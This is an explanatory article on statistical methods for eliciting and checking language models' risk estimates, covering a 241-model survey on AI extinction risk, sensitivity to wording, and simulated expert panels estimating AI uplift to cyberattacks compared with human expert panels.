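*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the largest comparison of runs and models on a risk judgement. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model also gave a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He ran the question five times at every reasoning setting a model offered, from none to maximum effort, without web access and at a total cost of about $35.

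The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom had answered it in the same words.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly favours the models, because each model's figure averages five runs, while each researcher answered only once. Single runs would probably have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

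More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones but agreed more closely with one another, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released from 5 March 2026 onwards and 5.5 for earlier ones. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best estimate, though the upper end of the interval was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort.

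### The intraclass correlation

To find out how much a single run reveals about a model, Kauk calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). This is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from lasting differences between the things being measured. Here those things are the models, each at a given reasoning setting, and the rest of the variance comes from repeated runs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

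For one run the ICC was 0.54, so nearly half of the variance was run-to-run variation. Averaging $k$ runs divides that part by $k$, which gives

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}}$$

and for five runs

$$\frac{5 \times 0.54}{1 + 4 \times 0.54} = \frac{2.70}{3.16} \approx 0.85$$

The same formula gives 0.92 for ten runs and 0.96 for twenty. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, running each question 50 times, and also found little benefit beyond about 20 runs. It cites a convention that classes an ICC below 0.60 as poor to moderate, so one run per model would be a weak basis for ranking the models in Kauk's study.

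Kauk's figures also allow a rough estimate in percentage points. If the ICC for all settings also holds for the default ones, a single run typically differs from the model's own average by

$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 4.6^2 \times \frac{0.46}{0.54}} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

If a model answers 10% one day and 14% the next, the difference is therefore probably random variation. Averaging five runs reduces the typical error to about 1.7 percentage points.

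The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is easy to misread because it depends on how much the things being measured differ from one another. If every model had the same long-run average, the ICC would be zero, even if each one varied little between runs. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a model scored the risk level of 57 medical interactions twice. The two scores matched exactly 88% of the time, but the ICC was only 0.16, probably because nearly all the interactions had the same risk level. For one model and one scenario, the standard deviation between runs is a better statistic to report.

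### Why agreement is not confirmation

Kauk argues that the models' agreement on about 10% is not independent evidence. Their overlapping training data probably includes published polls of experts, and developers have trained them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. He concludes that the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, and that models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

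Kauk also leaves open the possibility that newer models base their estimates partly on what they can do. Models have some ability to predict which questions they will answer correctly and to describe habits they acquired in training, and this self-knowledge may grow with capability. The closer agreement among newer models and the higher estimates from expensive ones fit this explanation, but they also fit a growing overlap in training data. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data, though neither test would show that 10% is correct.

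Questions with known answers show how large a shared error can be. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On the main set of 529 problems, 30% to 63% of single answers were wrong by a factor of more than 100, depending on the model.

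Averaging 30 runs of the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had erred in random directions on each problem, the reduction would have been 74–79%. About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors came from a mistake that all its runs on a problem shared. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same problems (their errors had a correlation of 0.60–0.69). These models were small and the task was unusually hard, so stronger models may make much smaller errors.

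A correlation between errors can be converted into an approximate number of independent opinions. For $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The three therefore counted as $3 / (1 + 2 \times 0.56) \approx 1.4$ independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models counted as about 3.5.

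Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more agreement between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. On one large set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

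Nobody can calculate $\bar\rho$ for Kauk's question, because the true probability is unknown. If $\bar\rho$ were 0.56, the 241 models would count as 1.8 independent opinions, and if it were 0.2, as about 5. Correlated models can still be right. The three frontier models' majority vote was correct on 93% of the pairs, more than any other group Hossain and colleagues tested.

### Rewording moral dilemmas

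Kauk used a single English wording, so his study doesn't test the effect of wording. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in several ways, and four older models judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The models could also ask for more information.

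Surface edits removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. To measure ordinary variation, the researchers had every original post judged three times and counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same.

| Model | Three runs not identical | Changed by surface edits | Changed by point of view |
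|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had little effect, since the 7.5% of verdicts that changed is within the 4–13% range by which the models disagreed with themselves. That range is a little too high for a fair comparison, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the usual verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the fair figure is between a third and two thirds of the one in the table, or roughly 3–6% overall. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the share of verdicts changed by surface edits exceeded even the uncorrected figure for each model. Surface edits therefore probably have a small real effect, but changing the point of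 view has a much larger one by any of these measures.

The cause of the larger effect is less clear. As well as changing the point of view, the researchers removed signs that the story came from Reddit and replaced the forum's crude answer labels with phrases such as "at fault". A model might judge a post written in the forum's slang by the forum's customs, and a neutral account by more general standards. Testing this would require changing the narrator and the labels separately.

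The order and position of the instructions also affected the verdicts. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable.

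When a model's verdict on the original post varied between repeated runs, an edit was roughly twice as likely to change it as when the verdict hardly varied. An analyst with many scenarios could therefore run each one a few times, then test rewordings mainly on those whose answers varied. A few scenarios with steady answers need testing too, because those answers can still depend on the wording.

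### The format of legal questions

Models can also give different answers when only the final question changes. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked about each one in nine formats. In one dispute, a policy covers accessories in the owner's car, and the question is whether a satnav damaged in an accident counts as an accessory.

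| Question | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is he not covered? | No |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes |
| A: covered. B: not covered. | A |
| A: not covered. B: covered. | B |

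Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement in all nine formats. Tossing a coin for every answer would have produced about 8. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeated sampling can't explain the differences.

Much of the inconsistency probably comes from the format of the questions rather than their insurance content. If a model always answered "yes" or "A", its answers would mean the claim was covered in five formats and not covered in four. One small Llama model's answers split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as they would if it had this habit. Models asked whether someone was *not* covered also often answered as if they had been asked whether he was covered.

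GPT-4, the strongest model, did much better. It gave the same judgement in at least eight formats for 68 disputes. Three of the four formats that caused the most trouble involve disagreement or a negated statement. When the researchers left out all four, GPT-4 was fully consistent on 92 disputes. A third of its judgements still changed between fairly ordinary questions.

People might also be confused by "Do you disagree that he is not covered?", but the human participants in the original insurance study saw only one format, so there is no human figure for comparison. The results are weak evidence about current models, because none of the models tested was a reasoning model and GPT-4 dates from 2023. But the researchers' worry about "prompt shopping" applies to any model whose answer depends on the format, since a lawyer could try several formats and report only the one that favours the client.

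Formatting can also undermine published findings. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study of whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preferences of the old models it tested.

### When a change of wording is neutral

A changed answer is a fault only if both wordings should get the same answer. According to *Hidden Measurement Error*, the versions must at least share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. By this standard, the point-of-view edits to the Reddit posts changed more than the wording, because the answer labels changed too.

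Probabilities offer the cleanest test of rewording, since a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs in questions about medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could recommend an action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but in only 0.6% did a model switch between recommending the action and advising against it. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and advised against the action when given the chance of failure. In a smaller test on three of the models, restating the probabilities in one standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%.

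Other small changes in wording carry information. Suppose you see wet ground and people with umbrellas and infer that it has rained. Learning that there is a water festival nearby should make you less sure, and hearing an unnamed person mention one should probably have a smaller effect. *Hearsay or Fact* (Jhang, 2026) compared "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that" across 15 combinations of model and set-up, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 13 of them, the models' probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less in the expected direction when the information was hearsay. That is reasonable, but in several of the set-ups hearsay also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend.

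Supposedly neutral surface edits to the Reddit posts can remove a material fact. One edit deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raises a different problem, because other people's opinions could be evidence about what happened or merely pressure to agree.

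Some rewordings should move an answer in only one direction, if at all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the survey that supplied Kauk's question. Some researchers in that survey instead gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. This is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it, so its probability can't be higher than the probability in the general question. Yet the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. This may be partly because different people answered the two versions, but the specific wording may also have brought a vivid possibility to mind.

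Before comparing two wordings, an analyst should write down anything a reader could infer from one but not the other. If there is nothing, the analyst can average the answers and report their spread as uncertainty about the estimate. Otherwise the wordings are different questions, and the average would not answer either one. Running ten neutral wordings of Kauk's question on every model would cost about $350 and would show how much of the 10% depends on the phrasing.

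## Using several simulated experts as a panel

In a panel of simulated experts, each run of the model answers as a specialist with a different background, and the analyst then combines the answers. The different backgrounds add deliberate variation to the chance variation between repeated runs of one prompt. SaferAI's panel works in a single round, while Lorenz and Fritz's is closer to the Delphi method because the experts can revise their estimates in a second round.

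### SaferAI's single round

Murray and colleagues run the following steps for each part of an attack and each level of AI ability:

1. The system prompt places the model in a workshop on AI-assisted crime, sets rules for estimating, and ends with the description of one expert.
2. The model analyses the test task that marks the limit of the hypothetical AI system's ability.
3. A user prompt returns this analysis to the model, along with the attackers, the target, the attack step and the baseline. The model criticises the analysis, then sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates.
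4. The model weighs the arguments and settles on a probability.
5. It looks for signs of overconfidence or underconfidence, asks whether the figure makes sense in the real world, and changes it if necessary.
6. It gives a final probability, a range, its confidence in the range, and a short rationale.
7. The analyst repeats this with four other experts and takes the mean of the five probabilities.

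The rules in the system prompt include not relying on round numbers, not inventing information, and being critical of the material supplied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the expert descriptions, which look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Red Team Operator |
| Focus | Simulating attackers and getting past security controls |
| Background | Leads a team that tests the defences of Fortune 500 companies |
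| Specificity | Hands-on knowledge of what works in practice |
| Trait | Strong emphasis on stealth |
| Approach | Looks at practical obstacles and real success rates |

An earlier study had used 50 experts with brief roles such as "macroeconomist". SaferAI used five to save time and money. Hoping for more varied answers, it wrote longer descriptions of the experts and ran the model at a temperature of 1.0.

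The five experts still share every other instruction, so a bias in the prompt affects all of them. SaferAI instructs them to allow for real-world friction, since people have to find and fix an AI system's mistakes. When Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates for two scenarios, including espionage by a government, implied that the AI systems of 2025 would reduce the harm. The experts cited friction in their rationales. That may be a sensible judgement, but the prompt had suggested it, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence for it.

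### Adding a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz also use five experts. For cybersecurity these are a defender with ten years' experience of detecting intrusions, a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst, and a compliance officer. Each description includes a way of reasoning. The defender looks for points where a company would detect the attack, for example, while the malware specialist starts from the technical details. Their procedure is as follows:

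1. The system prompt explains the Delphi process, describes the expert, and specifies the format of the answer. The user prompt contains the question and the evidence, which in the ransomware study was the worksheet from the human workshop.
2. Each expert independently gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
3. A mediator, which is another call to a language model, receives the estimates and reasons without the experts' identities. It summarises the spread, the points of agreement, and the main arguments for higher and lower values, and must not recommend a value.
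4. Each expert reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate with a brief justification.
5. The analyst combines the second-round estimates.

Keeping the experts' descriptions in one prompt and the evidence in the other makes it easy to change either alone. To move from cyberattacks to melting ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the simulated security staff with five climate specialists, including one who studies Greenland's glaciers and another who builds computer models of ice sheets.

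### What the descriptions add

In the ransomware study, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round. The same expert running on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 4.8 points, so changing the model mattered about twice as much as changing the expert. The effect of the expert descriptions may be even smaller than 2.4 points, because two runs with the same description would also differ somewhat by chance.

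Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", described as good at reasoning about probabilities but with no particular field. On the malware question, this changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Opus 4.1, and the direction of the change depended on the model. An analyst would therefore have reached much the same estimates without describing different specialists. Nobody knows the true answers, so the test can't establish which panel was more accurate.

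The descriptions had a clearer effect on the writing. GPT-5.1's simulated experts mentioned their role or background in about 19% of their rationales and Opus 4.1's in 10%, while the human experts never did. A reader could easily take a phrase such as "as a malware analyst" as evidence of separate expertise, although the same model, with the same training, wrote all five answers.

Jackson and colleagues are more favourable to descriptions and cite a study in which these improved models' answers. Research on simulating members of the public is mixed. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that the personal attributes used in such descriptions usually explain less than 10% of the variation in how people label text. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that more elaborate descriptions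 did not fundamentally improve models' imitation of people. This is a reason to doubt SaferAI's hope that longer descriptions would help. However, imitating a survey respondent is a different task from estimating a success rate.

Describing several experts to a model takes little effort, and one description might lead the model to mention an obstacle that it misses with the others. An analyst can use the panel to collect arguments but shouldn't count its answers as independent opinions.

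### How a revision can remove a correct answer

If four experts misread a question and one reads it correctly, the correct answer will look like an outlier in the summary, and the expert that gave it may revise its answer towards the others'. This happened on the ransom question, where the only Opus 4.1 expert to use the intended reading halved its estimate after seeing the panel's average.

The mediator is supposed to prevent this by passing on reasons as well as numbers. But it receives only the written rationales, and the Opus experts had left their starting figures out of those. The mediator could report that one estimate was much higher, but it could not detect that the experts were answering different questions. If every expert had to write down its interpretation of the question and its starting figure, the mediator could compare them.

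*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested standard debate between agents using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of questions with known answers. When the majority was wrong, agents that started with the correct answer switched to the majority's 23–51% of the time, depending on the set. When the majority was right, agents that started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one 65–79% of the time. Debate therefore helps when most of the panel starts out right and does harm when most of it shares a mistake. An analyst estimating a quantity that can't be observed can't tell which case applies.

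When simulated experts change their answers after a debate, the arguments may have little to do with it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examined how one round of debate eliminates disagreement. Most of the effect came from asking models to reconsider and showing them the others' answers, and the full debate added only a little more. A mediator could therefore try sending the arguments without the average or the range, so that experts can weigh the arguments without seeing a number to copy.

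*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of four models after they had given in to a unanimous group. Using a method that shows which words a model is ready to produce, it found that the models still represented an intermediate fact behind their original answer. They did so even when the researchers hid or removed that answer, so they weren't simply rereading it. A second-round estimate that matches the panel's may therefore mean only that the simulated expert went along with the group.

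### Which disagreement to report

In the ransomware study, mediation reduced the difference between experts on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers would see half a point of disagreement, although switching to the other model would change the answer by nearly nine times as much.

This contrast arises partly because each panel ran on a single model. The GPT-5.1 experts never received the Opus experts' estimates, so they could not revise their own in response. The estimates in a mixed panel might also have converged, which would have hidden the models' disagreement from the analyst.

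The spread of one panel's final estimates can hide a large disagreement between models, as it did for the number of criminal groups. The baseline was 10 groups. With the strongest AI system, GPT-5.1's panel gave an average of 27 in the first round, and Opus 4.1's gave 176. Revision within each panel did not resolve the difference, and the second-round medians were 27 and 175. Both panels named similar limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1's panel described the AI system as an assistant close to a senior specialist, while Opus 4.1's expected it to open technical work to many more people.

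Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. Even the first-round spread is a better guide to where uncertainty is greatest than to how large it is. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts varied less than human experts even though there was no second round, and they suggest that the five expert descriptions they used may have been too similar. The human experts also became more uncertain about the total damage as the AI system's ability increased, while the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

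Human panels converge too, but in the ransomware study the human experts converged less than the Opus experts. One measure of disagreement fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 for the Opus experts. GPT-5.1's experts disagreed little from the start, and their score fell only from 0.10 to 0.08. An analyst should report the first-round answers next to the final ones.

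### Whether a second round is worth running

SaferAI tried a second round in early experiments, but it did not significantly change the quality of the estimates, so SaferAI used only one. Murray and colleagues point out that human Delphi studies usually benefit from more rounds. One likely reason for the difference is that human experts bring facts the others don't know, while five copies of a model were trained on the same data.

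*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this on 202 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. Groups of three models made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and revised. The study scored each group's median forecast by *log loss*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened, so lower scores are better.

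When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were grouped together and all had the same information, revision reduced log loss from 0.501 to 0.481. That is like raising the probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. When the group was three copies of one model, log loss rose from 0.525 to 0.545, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for a gain in mixed groups is weak. The researchers ran four main comparisons without correcting for multiple tests, and the gain's $p$-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss the Bonferroni limit of 0.0125. Mixed groups that started with different information improved by a similar amount, but their results varied too much to rule out chance. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when the researchers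 combined the answers in the same way.

Lorenz and Fritz's evidence of accuracy doesn't support mediation either. In their tests with hidden success rates, where they could check the estimates, they took the mean of five experts' answers from a single round. They used mediated rounds in the studies whose true answers are unknown. Adding a second round to the hidden-rate tests would easily show whether it helps. The Cybench test with full information took 100 calls to GPT-5.1 and cost about $14, and a second round would probably add about the same.

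The best argument for mediation is that it can expose a problem with the question. One GPT-5.1 expert worked out from the summary that the others had misread the ransom question, which was more useful than any of the revised numbers. Current evidence favours taking the estimate from the first round and using a second round to look for misunderstandings, with the analyst reading the reasons for every large disagreement.

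### Combining the answers

Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for quantities with a few very high estimates. Suppose five experts put the number of criminal groups at 12, 15, 18, 20 and 85. The mean is 30 and the median is 18. The median is safer if the 85 is a mistake. But if the 85 is a real possibility, an analyst who wants the expected damage needs the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how high that estimate is. Neither helps when the experts have read the question in different ways. The mean of the Opus experts' first ransom estimates was $254,000, which matches neither reading.

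A *pooled distribution* keeps the whole range of opinion. In the sea-level study, each expert gave a median, a value with only a 5% chance that the truth lay below it, and one with a 5% chance that it lay above. The analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's three values, then averages the distributions:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F_j(x)$$

where $F_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s probability that the quantity is at most $x$, and $k$ is the number of experts. If one expert puts a success rate between 10% and 20% and another between 60% and 70%, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 35–45%, which both experts consider unlikely. The pooled distribution has two separate peaks, and the analyst can see that the experts disagree.

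This version gives every expert equal weight. The statistician Roger Cooke developed another version, which gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

For a chain of estimates, the order of the calculation matters too. Suppose one expert gives each of two attack steps a 20% chance of success, and another gives each step 80%. Averaging the experts first gives 50% per step, or 25% for both. Multiplying within each expert's answers and then averaging gives

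$$\frac{0.2^2 + 0.8^2}{2} = 0.34$$

To calculate the total risk, SaferAI repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws every quantity from that expert's answers, and multiplies them before combining results across experts. This preserves the correlation between an expert's answers, since someone who thinks AI helps a lot at one step tends to think so at the others.

The total depends on the experts' ranges as well as their best guesses. SaferAI's simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the earlier example of a very uncertain loss, the best guess was $200,000 but the mean was $475,000. An expert who kept that best guess but narrowed the range to $100,000–$300,000 would reduce the mean to $200,000. The AI system would then seem to have made attacks less harmful, although the expert had only become more certain. SaferAI's team believes this contributed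 to the apparent fall in risk in the two scenarios above.

### Shared or fresh context

An analyst can ask a simulated expert all the questions in one conversation or start a new conversation for each question. Lorenz and Fritz kept one conversation per expert when they repeated the human studies, because the human experts could also remember their earlier answers. They describe the choice as a trade-off between keeping related estimates consistent and keeping each estimate independent of earlier ones.

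SaferAI asked its simulated experts about one test task at a time, and they sometimes gave attackers with a stronger AI system a lower chance of success than attackers with a weaker one. The human experts, who saw all the tasks together, mostly avoided this. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing the tasks side by side may have led people to give steadily rising estimates, so the human estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The ranking of the tasks could also be wrong.

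A shared conversation can also carry a mistake forward. A simulated expert that misreads the ransom question at the first level of AI ability will probably repeat the misreading at the other four, and the answers will look reassuringly consistent. One compromise is to ask about all five levels of one quantity in the same conversation, then start a new conversation for the next quantity. Human experts in SaferAI's study estimated every quantity in the scenario because Murray and colleagues thought earlier estimates would help with later ones. An analyst who starts a new conversation should therefore at least include any earlier results that the next question depends on.

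### What a panel costs

Lorenz and Fritz reported the cost of repeating each human study with a panel of five and two rounds:

| Study | Model | Calls | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware question | GPT-5.1 | 55 | $1.69 | 5 minutes |
| Ransomware | GPT-5.1 | 100 | $10.94 | 11 minutes |
| Ransomware | Opus 4.1 | 100 | $75.59 | 11 minutes |
| Sea level | GPT-5.1 | 270 | $16.99 | 24 minutes |
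| Sea level | Opus 4.1 | 270 | $74.01 | 13 minutes |

The malware study needed 55 calls because each of its five questions took five first-round answers, one summary and five revisions. The ransomware study used about ten times as much input per call, partly because the model has to reprocess the growing conversation each time. The reported experiments cost about $530 in total, or $1,200 including trial and discarded runs.

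A human study like SaferAI's takes weeks or months of experts' time. The table leaves out work that people still have to do, such as writing the scenario and researching the baseline. SaferAI also had a cybersecurity expert review all the models' estimates of AI's effect to find implausible ones.

At these prices, money is better spent on a second model than on more experts from the first. In the ransomware study, adding GPT-5.1's panel to Opus 4.1's raises the cost from about $76 to $87, and reveals that GPT-5.1's estimate of the number of criminal groups is less than a sixth of Opus 4.1's.

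## Comparing the answers with expert judgement

When nobody can observe the true value, an analyst can still compare a model's answers with experts' answers to the same question. Lorenz and Fritz did this for three published studies, on malware, ransomware and sea level. Other researchers have compared models with experts at judging research proposals, scoring software flaws and forecasting events.

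### What a fair comparison needs

The model needs the same briefing as the experts. Otherwise it might do worse only because it had less information, or better only because it could search the web for more. Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated experts the Cybench task descriptions for the malware questions and the workshop's own worksheet for the ransomware questions.

The study also has to publish each expert's estimate, because an average hides disagreement. Ten experts average 50% if they all answer about 50%, or if five answer 20% and five answer 80%. A model's answer of 70% would be out of line with the first group but unremarkable beside the second. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question about human extinction disagreed so much that almost any answer up to 70% would match some of theirs. Experts' written reasons also help, because they can show that the model's answer was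 based on a different interpretation of the question, as happened with the ransom question.

The experts' answers must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may repeat them. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1's in January 2025. The malware study appeared in March 2025 and the ransomware study in December 2025, so neither model could have learned the results. But a model trained in 2026 could have learned the experts' answers from the malware paper, which prints every expert's estimates and reasons.

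Finally, the analyst needs to know how far experts differ among themselves. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean absolute difference:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert m_i - h_i\rvert$$

where $m_i$ is the model panel's answer to question $i$, $h_i$ is the human panel's, and $n$ is the number of questions. A difference of 5 percentage points is large if two panels of experts would differ by 1 point, and small if they would differ by 15.

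### The malware study

Murray and colleagues divided their malware experts into two panels that worked separately on the same material. They put people from the same organisation on different panels and made sure each panel had members from the public and private sectors. They excluded two experts who had misread the question, and two others had to leave after an hour. That left four people in Panel A and three in Panel B for the two easiest tasks, and three and two for the rest.

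The table gives the average of each panel's final estimates, calculated from the individual answers. The baseline, without an AI system, was 25%.

| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% |
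| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% |

The panels differed by 16.6 points on average and by almost 34 on the hardest task. Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Panel B reasoned that hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas developing real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. Its members also thought that few criminals would know how to get good results from such a system.

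Discussion within each panel could widen the gap between the two panels' estimates. On Just Another Pickle Jail, the first estimates averaged 51.7% in Panel A and 33.5% in Panel B. After the discussions, the gap had grown from about 18 points to 25, mainly because one member of Panel A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%. On the last task, a member of Panel B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the exercise was to whether it resembled a real network.

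Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to panels of five simulated experts. GPT-5.1's panel differed from Panel A by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's panel by 12.8. Both were closer to Panel A than Panel B was.

The models agreed much less with Panel B. Since the human panels were 16.6 points apart, GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least $16.6 - 5.0 = 11.6$ points from Panel B's on average. Opus 4.1's estimates were even further away, because they were generally above Panel A's, which were above Panel B's. If Murray and colleagues had recruited only Panel B, the same answers would have made both models seem to overestimate the danger.

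Simple rules also come close to the experts' answers. Answering 25%, the baseline, for every task would give estimates that differ from Panel B's by only 6.1 points. Estimates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% would differ from Panel A's by 3.5 points, less than GPT-5.1's did. Such figures are easy to choose after seeing Panel A's answers, so the comparison isn't fair. But it shows that, with five questions in order of difficulty, we can't tell knowledge of cybersecurity from a habit of raising the estimate each time. Some of the human experts said they had felt tempted to raise theirs in this way. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts could see their earlier answers and may have done the same. Giving each panel the tasks in a random order would reduce the problem.

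The disagreement over Unbreakable is more informative than the averages. The two models' panels estimated 51% and 61%, while the human panels estimated 30% and 39%. This task alone accounts for about half of GPT-5.1's total difference from Panel A. The briefing gave the fastest team's time as 123 minutes, but several experts used their knowledge of the work to discount this figure, suspecting that it overstated the difficulty. One thought the task was tedious and required less creativity than the one before, and Panel A gave it a slightly lower probability than it gave Network Tools. Lorenz and Fritz suggest the inflated time may explain the models' higher estimates, which would mean the models did not discount it.

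### The ransomware study

For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The researchers compared these experts' estimates for the attack on a small company with those of simulated experts running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model's estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of getting into the company's network, were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. It also estimated a much smaller increase in total expected damage, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

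Multiplication can produce a gap that large from smaller ones. Suppose the model's estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the loss per attack are each 55% below the experts'. Even if every probability matches, the model's total is

$$0.45^3 \approx 0.09$$

of theirs, or about an eleventh. The human total also depended heavily on its highest values. Its average was above the range that contained the middle half of the results, so the comparison is partly with a few very high estimates.

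The model and the experts may agree on probabilities partly because probabilities have an upper limit. If a step already succeeds half the time without AI, an estimate can at most double that rate, but an expert could multiply the number of criminal groups by twenty. Murray and colleagues give the same explanation for why the human experts differed more among themselves on quantities. Comparing the model with someone who always repeats the baseline would show how much of its closeness to the experts required judgement about AI.

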